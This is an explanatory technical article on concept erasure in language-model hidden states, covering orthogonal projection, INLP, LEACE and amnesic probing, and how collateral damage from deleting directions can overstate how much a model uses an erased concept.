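# Collateral damage when erasing information from neural representations

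## Erasing a concept to test whether a model uses it

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal states so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them. The concept might be the grammatical number of a noun, the sentiment of a review or the gender of the person a text describes. Some engineers erase a concept because they want it gone, while researchers who study how networks work erase it to test whether the network uses it. If the network performs much worse when run again without the concept, they infer that the network was using it.

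An edit that deletes a concept can also disturb unrelated computation, and the network then does worse both because it lost the concept and because of the disturbance. The part of the decline caused by the disturbance is collateral damage, and a researcher who overlooks it will overestimate the concept's importance.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token by a vector of d numbers called the hidden state, where d is typically in the hundreds or thousands. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. By the last token of a prompt, the model has taken in every earlier token, and it computes the next token from only the final-layer hidden state at that position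 (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026).

We can picture a hidden state h as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and a direction as an arrow w of length one. The dot product w·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far h extends along w.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up with two functions. The original model f maps an input x to an output y, producing the hidden state f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as a part-of-speech tag. The researcher labels some inputs with z, trains g on their hidden states while f stays frozen, and reports g's accuracy on new inputs.

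In the simplest case, the probe is linear and the concept has two values. The probe computes w·h + b, where b is a constant, and predicts "plural" if the result is positive and "singular" if it is negative. The vector w is then the concept direction. A concept with more values, such as part of speech, usually takes several directions, which together span a concept subspace. Erasing a concept by deleting directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. Whether they do is an empirical question.

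### A readable concept need not be a used one

High probe accuracy shows that a concept can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov explains that the model f and the probe g are trained in separate steps, and that measuring g's accuracy doesn't involve the task f performs. The accuracy would be the same whatever the later layers did with the hidden state.

A probe can read a concept that the model doesn't use for more than one reason. Earlier layers may have used the concept, and the information may still be present in later ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "leftover" information in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the concept, as word frequency is with part of speech.

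Bracket strings are a simple example of the gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. After the opening brackets ( [ {, the depth is three, and if a closing bracket comes next it must be }, because { was opened last. Choosing the right type of closing bracket requires knowing the last opener, but not the depth. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) concludes that the depth can still be decoded from small transformers, but that their predictions hardly depend on the directions a depth probe finds.

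According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that align best with a probe's weights need not be the ones the model uses, so only an intervention can show which ones matter. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some hidden states influence the answer even though a linear probe reads the count from them only weakly.

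### Deleting a direction

The basic intervention is orthogonal projection. For one direction w of length one, it replaces each hidden state h by

h' = h − (w·h)w

The number w·h is the amount of h that lies along w. Multiplying it by w turns it back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector out. Since w has length one, w·w = 1, and therefore w·h' = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0. The probe now gives every hidden state the same score, b, and can do no better than a constant guess. Along any direction u at right angles to w nothing changes: u·h' = u·h. (If w does not have length one, the formula needs a division by its squared length, which is how Barez and colleagues write it.)

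Take a hidden state with only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), and the concept direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then

w·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2

h' = (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

The dot product of w with the new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as intended. The squared length of the vector has fallen from 14 to 10, a drop equal to the square of w·h. The third entry is unchanged. But removing a single direction has changed both of the first two entries, so a later layer that uses the first entry for an unrelated purpose now receives 0.8 instead of 2.

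For k directions w₁ to wₖ, each of length one and all at right angles to one another, the edit subtracts each part in turn:

h' = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − … − (wₖ·h)wₖ

If the directions are the rows of a matrix W, this becomes h' = (I − WᵀW)h, where I is the identity matrix. Probe directions are seldom perpendicular, so the researcher first replaces them with a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace. Otherwise the formula would subtract any shared part twice. Here, the rank of an erasure always means k, the number of directions deleted. In standard linear algebra, the matrix I − WᵀW has rank d − k, the number of directions that survive. In the three-number example, also deleting (0, 0, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), and every hidden state now lies on one line. Deleting a third perpendicular direction would leave only zeros.

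Erasing even a two-valued concept can require deleting more than one direction (k > 1). After the first deletion, the original probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the edited states may still detect the concept along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the process. It trains a linear probe, deletes the probe's directions, and trains another on what remains. It stops when no linear probe does better than guessing, by which point k may be large.

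### The inference, premise by premise

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned erasure into a test of use, with INLP as the eraser. Their starting intuition is that if a model uses a property for a task, taking the property away should make the model worse at the task. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe could read the concept from the hidden states.
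2. The edit removed the concept.
3. The edit changed nothing else that matters to the task.
4. Performance on the task fell.
5. So the model used the concept.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Suppose a researcher erases the subject's grammatical number from the model's representations, and the model then gives "opens" and "open" similar probabilities. The model appears to have been using the number of "boy" to choose the verb.

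Researchers can check the fourth premise by direct measurement, and the first almost as directly. On the first, Elazar and colleagues hold that a model cannot be using a property that a probe predicts no better than chance. That is too strong if the probe is linear because, as Barez and colleagues point out, low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple for the form in which the model stores the property.

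Researchers can test the second premise by training a new probe on the edited hidden states and seeing whether it fails to predict the concept. A linear probe's failure shows only that the concept is no longer linearly readable. Some of it may survive in a form that a nonlinear layer can still use, and Elazar and colleagues warn that later layers can sometimes recover what the edit removed from an earlier one. If the second premise is false, the model keeps using whatever remains, so performance falls too little and the researcher underestimates how much the model uses the concept.

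If the third premise is false, the test errs in the opposite direction and overestimates how much the model uses the concept, because performance falls for unrelated reasons. A model that doesn't use the concept at all can seem to depend on it. Elazar and colleagues name two ways this can happen. First, any change to a hidden state may reduce performance, whether or not it removes information the task needs. Second, the edit may remove information that correlates with the concept. For example, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its syntactic function, so an edit aimed at the function may also remove some information about position. In the sentence about the boy, the edit might degrade information about the number of "keys", or about some property of the verb that the researcher did not label.

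Researchers cannot verify the third premise directly, because they would need a list of everything else the task depends on, and with such a list they would hardly need the experiment. Philosophers of causation face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes patients who take a drug that does nothing but recover faster because of the placebo effect, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery even though the drug does not cause it. To rule out such cases, the entry requires interventions to be "surgical". Collateral damage violates two of the conditions for this: the intervention must not affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the thing it is meant to change, and it must leave the other causes of the outcome as they were.

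Canby and colleagues call the property behind the second premise completeness (how fully the edit changes the target concept) and the one behind the third selectivity (how little it changes other properties), and they hold that only edits with both support conclusions about use. The two pull against each other. The more powerful an edit is, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, the more of the concept it can reach and the more damage it may do to the rest of the representation. A researcher who keeps deleting directions in order to be sure of the second premise is therefore putting the third at risk. (The word "selectivity" also has an older meaning, from work by Hewitt and Liang, where it describes a probe rather than an edit: the gap between the probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones.)

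A model may use a concept even if erasing it does not hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues take such a result as grounds for saying that the property contributes little to how the model solves the task, but Barez and colleagues observe that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, deleting the depth and distance directions barely hurt the predictions, although other interventions showed that these directions take part in computing attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Whether or not performance falls, the test covers only the layers after the edit. A concept that is still present at the edit but was used only in earlier layers will therefore count as unused, which is misleading for the network as a whole even though it is correct for the later layers.

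### Target effect and collateral damage

The observed fall in performance mixes two things, and a simple sum separates them on paper:

observed drop = target effect + collateral damage

The target effect is the part of the observed drop in performance caused by losing the concept, and collateral damage is the part caused by disturbing anything else. Either can be zero, or negative if the edit removes something that was hurting the model's performance. If collateral damage is positive, the observed drop exceeds the target effect by that amount.

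This is bookkeeping, and it is exact only if the two terms do not interact. Let P(1, 1) stand for performance before the edit, with the first slot for the concept and the second for everything else, and write 0 for whatever the edit has spoiled. An ideal edit would yield P(0, 1), so the target effect is P(1, 1) − P(0, 1). An edit that did the damage and spared the concept would yield P(1, 0), so collateral damage is P(1, 1) − P(1, 0). The real edit yields P(0, 0). The two terms add up to the real drop only when

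P(1, 1) − P(0, 1) − P(1, 0) + P(0, 0) = 0

The two terms need not add up to the observed drop. If a model can reach the right answer through either the concept or some other cue, losing one of them doesn't reduce accuracy, so both terms are zero. Yet losing both takes accuracy from 90 per cent to a chance level of 50. If the model instead needs the concept and the other cue together, losing either one lowers accuracy to 50 per cent. Each term is then 40 points and the sum is 80, but the real drop is 40 because accuracy is already at chance once one is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a nonlinear system the effect of changing one cause depends on the values of the others. Neural networks are nonlinear almost everywhere, so any figure that comes from subtracting estimated damage from an observed drop is approximate.

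### Two families of check

Researchers look for collateral damage by changing either the intervention or the thing they measure.

One control deletes random directions instead of the concept directions. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced amnesic probing on the language model BERT, delete an equal number of randomly chosen directions and measure performance on the same task. Random directions have no special tie to the concept, so the resulting drop in performance estimates how much an edit of that size hurts the task regardless of the concept. If this drop is as large as the drop from deleting the concept directions, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept. The estimate depends on how the size of an edit is measured, because two edits that delete the same number of directions can remove very different amounts of the hidden states' length.

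A researcher can also keep the edit the same and test the model on a control task, one that should not depend on the erased concept. For instance, after erasing the number of the subject, one could ask the model to fill in missing prepositions, and any drop in performance would be collateral damage. Canby and colleagues do something similar inside the model, using probes to compare how readable other properties are before and after the edit. Choosing a control task is difficult because the damage may affect something the task doesn't test, or the task may turn out to need the erased concept. Hewitt and Liang used "control task" to mean something else, a set of random labels that a probe can learn only by memorising.

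Neither check directly measures how much the edit hurts the task for reasons other than removing the concept. Researchers have to infer this from how much a different edit hurts the same task (a random control) or how much the same edit hurts a different task (a control task). Alternatively, they can use an erasure method designed to cause less damage, such as LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which prevents any linear probe from detecting the concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

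## How deleting a direction disturbs other computation

Each unit in a later layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state it receives. If the vector u holds the unit's weights, that sum is u·h, a linear readout of the hidden state. Deleting a concept direction w of length one turns h into h' = h − (w·h)w, so the readout becomes

u·h' = u·h − (u·w)(w·h)

The deletion has changed the readout by −(u·w)(w·h). Only w·h varies from one input to the next, so squaring the change and averaging over inputs gives

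mean squared damage = (u·w)² × mean of (w·h)²

The first factor measures the overlap between the readout and the deleted direction, w. It is zero if the two are perpendicular, and it grows as they line up or as the unit's weights get larger. The second factor is the energy along w, or how much of the hidden states' squared length lies in that direction. Deleting w changes the readout only if both factors are nonzero, so even a readout that overlaps heavily with w barely changes if the hidden states hardly extend along w.

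In the earlier three-number example, w was (0.6, 0.8, 0), w·h was 2, and deleting w lowered the first entry from 2 to 0.8. The formula gives the same drop. A unit that reads only the first entry has u = (1, 0, 0), so u·w = 0.6 and its readout changes by −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. A unit that reads only the third entry has u·w = 0, so its readout stays the same. Deleting several perpendicular directions changes a readout by the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone.

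The formula covers every readout, including those through which the network uses the concept. Changes in those readouts are part of the intended effect, and only changes in the others are collateral damage.

The energy along a direction does not, by itself, reliably predict how much harm deleting it will do. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) pushes the hidden states of world models, networks that predict how an environment will develop, a fixed distance along one direction at a time and records how much the predictions worsen. Because every push has the same length, the result reflects how sensitive the later computation is to each direction, which the overlap factor in the formula represents. For predictions 40 steps ahead, the later computation tended to be less sensitive to directions with more variance in all three models (the correlations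 were −0.36, −0.26 and −0.41), though this pattern did not extend to long horizons. Depending on the model, pushing along the most sensitive direction did between 13.5 and 118.8 times as much damage as pushing along the least sensitive.

### Features that share directions

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose features A and B are stored along directions of length one with dot product ρ. Deleting B's direction leaves A with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. A keeps 99 per cent if ρ is 0.1, 75 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and nothing if the two directions are exactly opposite (ρ = −1).

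Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured the extreme case in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, in this case squeezing 16 features into four numbers. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, with a size between 0.2 and 1. In 30 of these models, they fixed A and B in opposite directions and then deleted B's direction. The mean squared error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. A model that ignored the input and always output zero for A would have a lower error, about 0.041. LEACE did hardly any better than deleting the direction, at 0.0440. Averaged over all 15 features other than B, the error rose only from 0.0228 to 0.0276, so the damage to A was far greater than the damage to a typical feature.

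An eraser can spare A by using an oblique projection, which removes B along a slanted path instead of a perpendicular one. But as Samanta and colleagues prove, any linear map that removes B and leaves A exactly as it was must stretch some hidden state by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

That is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99. The closer the two directions are, the more the map amplifies some other direction, and if they lie on the same line, no such map exists.

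Networks sometimes learn nearly opposite directions on their own. In another 1,200 training runs, Samanta and colleagues let the autoencoders learn their own directions for features A and B. The directions ended up nearly opposite (ρ below −0.9) in 13 of 240 runs when the data didn't restrict how often the two features occurred together, and in 116 of 240 under the strongest restriction. The restriction also changed how often each feature occurred, so the runs don't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. These are toy models, and the rates are weak evidence about large language models.

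There is some evidence of shared directions in language models too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which pushing a model's hidden states towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Erasing sentiment might well alter refusals for the same reason. The paper adds that some of the overlap may come from the features themselves, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment. In such cases it is hard to tell whether a side effect of erasure is collateral damage or part of removing the concept.

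### Deleting many directions at once

Even directions that have nothing to do with a readout will weaken it if a researcher deletes enough of them. Take any set of d perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a hidden state's coordinates along them add up to its squared length. If the set is random, no direction in it is special, so each one carries on average 1/d of the total. Deleting k random perpendicular directions therefore removes on average

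k/d

of the squared length. A readout shrinks in the same proportion: averaged over random choices of the k directions, u·h falls to (1 − k/d) times its former value.

In the standard BERT model, which has 768 dimensions, one random direction carries about 0.13 per cent of a vector's squared length, and a hundred carry about 13 per cent. Because INLP can delete many directions over its rounds, the control used by Elazar and colleagues deletes the same number of random directions. Deleting k of d directions also limits later layers to at most d − k independent linear readouts, whatever their weights.

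Deleting a few random directions has almost no effect. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tested 472 combinations of a concept and a transformer. In each, it deleted the concept direction and, for comparison, ten random directions one at a time. Deleting the concept direction removed an average of 66.3 per cent of the separation between the concept's classes, while deleting a random direction removed about 1/d, where d is the dimensionality of the space. The paper concludes that its random baseline measures this dimensionality and carries no information about the concept.

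Directions that researchers extract from the same network need not overlap at the random rate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasted reckless and cautious speakers in a model with 5,120 dimensions and extracted four directions for each of four unrelated subject areas. Two random four-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on a scale where 1 means identical. The extracted subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times as much. The k/d rule gives the damage from deleting random directions, but deleting a direction that the network uses for several tasks can do far more damage than its rank suggests.

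### Setting a coordinate to zero

The energy along w has two parts. For any quantity, the mean of the square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. If the hidden states have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 along w, then

mean of (w·h)² = 1² + 5² = 26

Orthogonal projection sets this coordinate to zero for every input, at a mean squared change of 26. The alternative is to set it to its mean, m:

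h' = h − (w·h − m)w

Now the mean squared change is only the variance, 1. Both edits give every hidden state the same coordinate along w, so they remove the same information. The other 25 units come from shifting every hidden state by the same amount. That shift can't help hide the concept, because a probe can't use a constant to tell the classes apart. It can still do harm, because the later layers were trained with the 5 in place. A classifier retrained after the edit could adjust its constant term to offset the shift, but a frozen model can't.

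*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in the hidden states of the language model LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the typical magnitude of about 0.2. They appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages 2,556.8 across inputs, with a standard deviation of only 141. Setting it to zero therefore changes it about 330 times as much, in mean squared terms, as setting it to its mean.

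Sun and colleagues tried both edits on all the massive activations in a single layer. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and accuracy on five standard tests of reasoning and reading.

| Model and edit | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unedited | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
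| LLaMA2-13B, unedited | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of typical activations did no harm, so the number of deleted coordinates doesn't explain the collapse caused by zeroing massive activations. Lost information doesn't explain it either, because replacing the massive activations with their means from a different collection of text worked as well as keeping the real values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated both edits on more model families, including GPT-2, Falcon and Phi-2, and questions whether removing massive activations always hurts.

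Erasing a concept direction w would cause the same problem if w had even a small component along one of these coordinates, although these experiments did not erase concepts. If w has an entry of 0.01 there, the massive activation alone adds about 25.6 to w·h, and setting w·h to zero removes all of it. The formula in *LEACE* (2023) avoids this by including a constant term that preserves the mean.

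### Probes that pick up correlated features

In the formula, w can be any direction. Researchers want the direction along which the network stores the concept, but they usually have to estimate it with a probe trained only to predict labels. If the labels correlate with another feature in the hidden state, the probe may put weight on that feature too. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the other feature, even if the network stores it at right angles to the concept.

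Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen under conditions that ought to suit the probe very well. They consider a main task, such as predicting a person's profession, and a concept to erase, such as gender. Both have two possible labels. A frozen encoder turns the text into a hidden state, and INLP tries to remove the concept from it. Their theorem assumes the following:

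- The hidden state splits into task features t and concept features c, which occupy separate coordinates.
- The concept features alone allow a linear probe to label every training example correctly.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only c, the task features also separate the two concept labels.
- Training finds the maximum-margin probe, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, and the hidden states are centred on zero.

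By the second assumption, the probe has no accuracy to gain from the task features. It has margin to gain, however. Let v·c be the score of the best probe that uses only the concept features, scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 on the correct side. Now tilt it slightly:

new score = α(v·c) + ‖v‖√(1 − α²)(e·t)

Here α is just below 1, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and e is a unit vector in the task features that puts the nearest examples on their correct sides, as the third assumption allows. The new weights are exactly as long as the old ones, so the scores are comparable. With α = 0.99, each of the nearest examples loses 0.01 from the first term and gains 0.14 × ‖v‖ × (its distance along e) from the second. With α = 0.999, the loss is 0.001 and the multiplier is still 0.045. So however small the distance along e, a small enough tilt makes the gain exceed the loss. The remaining examples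 started with scores above 1, and a small enough loss still leaves them above 1. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so maximum-margin training never produces the clean probe.

We can follow the consequences with one task feature and one concept feature. Suppose that the clean direction for gender is (0, 1) but the probe finds (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is profession. Two people have the same profession and different genders, with hidden states (1, 2) and (1, −2). Deleting the probe's direction gives

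(1, 2) → (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) → (1.6, −1.2)

A classifier that uses only the sign of the first entry assigned both people the same profession before the edit. It now assigns them different ones, because the erasure made its output depend on gender. With the clean direction, the overlap u·w would have been zero, and the formula would have given no damage.

The theorem describes three kinds of harm. If the probe uses both concept and task features, the first deletion mixes them, as in the example, and no later projection can undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. If the probe uses only task features, the first deletion damages them and leaves the concept untouched, though Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely. Each further round also shortens the hidden state, provided that the new probe direction isn't a combination of earlier ones and the original state had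 some length along it, and enough rounds can reduce the state to zero.

### Erasing a concept that the classifier does not use

To test whether this happens outside the theorem, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the answer. They then ran INLP on the classifiers. Removing the concept should not affect accuracy in this setup, so any drop is collateral damage.

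The experiments used four datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "never". In Twitter-PAN16, the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the author's gender. In Twitter-AAE, the task is to classify a tweet's sentiment, and the concept is the author's race. In the fourth dataset, which is synthetic, the task is to spot number words, and the concept is the length of the text. For the first three, the hidden states came from RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, fine-tuned on the main task.

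For each dataset they varied κ, the share of the probe's training examples on which the task label and the concept label agree. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are unrelated, and 1 means they always match. On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing for every κ they tried except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent, again except at κ = 0.5. On the synthetic data, accuracy fell to 50 per cent at all values of κ, though it fell faster when κ was high. Correlated labels can't fully explain the drop there. The lost rank may have contributed, since those hidden states have only 100 dimensions and INLP ran for about 20 rounds.

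The probe's accuracy before the first deletion helps explain the results on real data. With κ at 0.5, accuracy was about 50 per cent, as it should be if the hidden states contain little of the concept. It rose with κ because the probe was predicting the concept from the task features. An experimenter who saw only that accuracy would have concluded that the concept was present, deleted the task features while trying to delete the concept, and taken the fall in performance as evidence that the model used the concept. On this basis, Kumar and colleagues claim that amnesic probing can indicate that a model uses a concept when it does not.

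Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. On the synthetic data with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped in the seventh round, which is a natural point to stop. By then, changing the length of the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the erasure.

Kumar and colleagues also retrained the classifier after every round, on the synthetic data, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE, to test whether the information was still there and the frozen classifier could simply no longer use it. The damage was milder, but accuracy still fell by more than 20 per cent when κ was above 0.8. On the real datasets, the hidden states got shorter without approaching zero, contrary to one of the theorem's predictions. They suggest this is probably because the encoder also stores features unrelated to the concept labels, which the probes do not affect.

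### Which assumptions a large language model may not meet

The assumption that task and concept features occupy different coordinates is the least realistic one for a large language model, because superposition makes features overlap. Without it, the proof no longer applies as written, but erasure doesn't get easier, since overlapping features are harder to separate than perpendicular ones. Concepts such as sentiment also have ambiguous cases, so their own features may not predict every label. A probe then gains accuracy as well as margin by using correlated features, which should make the problem worse.

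The assumption about training matters more, because researchers usually fit probes with a logistic loss, which approaches the maximum-margin solution only if the classes are separable and training continues indefinitely. A regularised probe, or one whose training stops early, may point in a different direction, with more or less tilt. In the experiments on real datasets, each probe made just one pass through its training data before the next deletion, so poorly fitted probes may account for some of the damage. They can't easily explain the difference between κ = 0.5 and the higher values, since the training was the same for both.

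Finally, the theorem concerns a linear classifier applied directly to the edited state, with one binary task. When a language model is edited at a middle layer, many nonlinear layers follow, and they may repair some of the damage or add to it. The model's task is to predict the next token, and how strongly that token correlates with the concept depends on the text the researcher picks. The results at κ = 0.5 suggest that balancing the probe's training data, so that the concept label does not predict the task label, prevents much of the harm, although a researcher can balance only the features that someone has labelled.

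Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every removal method built on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways, but they tested only INLP and adversarial training, in which an encoder learns to defeat a probe. Whether or not the conjecture holds, they recommend testing a removal method before trusting it, by applying it to a classifier known not to use the concept and checking that nothing changes.

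### Hidden states unlike any seen in training

The damage formula describes one linear readout, but the layers after an edit are nonlinear. Most transformers divide each hidden state by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. In the three-number example, the deletion reduced the squared length from 14 to 10. After rescaling, the third entry is √1.4, or about 1.18, times as large as it would have been without the deletion, even though the deleted direction has no overlap with it.

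An edit can also make nonlinear units behave in ways they rarely do on ordinary inputs. For example, a unit might output 2 − w·h when that number is positive and zero otherwise. If w·h has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the unit almost always outputs zero. Setting w·h to zero makes it output 2 on every input, so the units it feeds into receive a signal they hardly ever received in training.

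Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push hidden states away from the range a model naturally produces. They distinguish harmless departures, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. In the pernicious case, the experiment measures how the model behaves in a state it would never reach by itself, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

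Keeping the mean reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose there are equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, with coordinates along w near −3 for singular nouns and near +3 for plural ones. The mean is near zero, so setting every coordinate to the mean gives all the hidden states a value that no real noun has. The later layers might treat such a state as neither singular nor plural, as the researcher hopes, or they might do something unrelated to number.

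Small changes to a hidden state can do little harm. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, moving a hidden state by 5 per cent of its length along the leading direction made the predictions no worse. Moving it by 25 per cent raised the error by 18.1 per cent, and moving it by its full length raised the error by 128.8 per cent.

Errors can also build up when a researcher edits several layers, as *LEACE* does when it erases a concept from every layer of a language model. Since transformer layers add to the vector they receive, an error made early travels onwards and also distorts what the later layers compute from it. As a rough model, suppose that each edit introduces an error of size e and each layer multiplies the error it inherits by g. If the errors all point the same way, then after ten edited layers the total is

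e(1 + g + g² + … + g⁹)

The total error is 10e when g = 1, about 16e when g = 1.1, and about 6.5e when g = 0.9, where the layers dampen errors. Errors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the true total may be smaller. Edits to earlier layers also change the input to later ones, so a direction estimated from a later layer's normal hidden states may no longer match the concept. The researcher therefore has to fit each eraser on states that the earlier edits have already altered.

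## The first random-direction control: amnesic probing on BERT

When Elazar and colleagues published amnesic probing in 2021, they included two checks for collateral damage: deleting random directions, and giving the erased labels back to the model. They ran both on the base version of BERT, a language model whose training task is to fill in words hidden from a sentence. They asked whether BERT uses the following properties of a word when it predicts that word:

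- its dependency label, which names its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object (41 labels)
- its fine-grained part of speech (45 labels)
- its coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb (12 labels)
- its named-entity label, which marks the names of people, places and the like (19 labels)
- whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one (two labels each)

In their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues edited the hidden state after BERT's last layer. They note in slides from the same year that this state is then only multiplied by a matrix, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Each score is therefore a linear readout, the case that the damage formula describes. There is no later nonlinear layer that could recover information a linear eraser leaves behind.

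### INLP, round by round

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender and race. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the property to be removed, then projects every hidden state onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of states whose dot product with every weight vector is zero. A classifier for 41 labels has 41 weight vectors, but one vector is enough for two labels. After the last round, the method combines the projections from all rounds into one projection matrix.

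Elazar and colleagues trained each classifier on 100,000 randomly chosen tokens. They stopped when a classifier's accuracy on separate data was within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is 11.44 per cent for dependency labels.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors for individual words. At first, a linear classifier could tell stereotypically male words from female ones with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.7 per cent after deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", and to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP instead. After 35 rounds it was 49.3 per cent, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent.

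Ravfogel and colleagues prove that directions from different rounds are orthogonal. They also point out that, of all the projections onto a given classifier's nullspace, the orthogonal projection changes the hidden states least. But this minimises the change only for the directions the classifier found. Another method might hide the same property by deleting far fewer directions.

### The random control

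For the random control, Elazar and colleagues drew one random vector from a uniform distribution for each direction INLP had deleted, and made a projection from these vectors in the same way. If random deletion did less harm than INLP, they concluded that INLP had removed directions important to the task. Otherwise, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

That wording is more careful than the wording in an earlier version of the paper. In *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took similar harm from both edits to mean that the property was not significant for the task. The later rule is better because two edits can do equal harm by destroying nearly everything.

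The first experiment left the word to be predicted visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it, which it did about 94 per cent of the time. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each edit and the number of deleted directions as a share of its 768 dimensions. The accuracy before editing has two values because the properties come from two datasets.

| Erased property | Directions deleted | Share of 768 | Unedited | Random deletion | INLP |
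|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 96.1% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 7.05% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 76.2% | 94.12% | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 34.4% | 94.12% | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Named entity | 133 | 17.3% | 94.00% | 92.56% | 83.14% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 4.7% | 94.00% | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 2.9% | 94.00% | 93.86% | 94.32% |

Coarse part of speech is the most convincing case. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32.2 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by 4.5, so the number of directions explains little of the loss. For dependency labels, INLP lowered accuracy by 87.1 points and random deletion by 81.8. By the k/d rule, deleting 738 random directions removes 96 per cent of a hidden state's squared length on average, and any property would look important after an edit that large. Dependency labels still count as used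 under the rule for reading the control, because accuracy was lower after INLP (7.05) than after random deletion (12.31). But that rule sets no minimum gap, and the table gives only one random result per property, so it doesn't show how much another draw would differ.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. They also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between BERT's word probabilities before and after an edit, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they differ more. This measure shows the same pattern. Erasing coarse part of speech gives a divergence of 3.21, against 0.36 for the random-direction control, but for dependency labels the two values are close, at 8.53 and 8.11.

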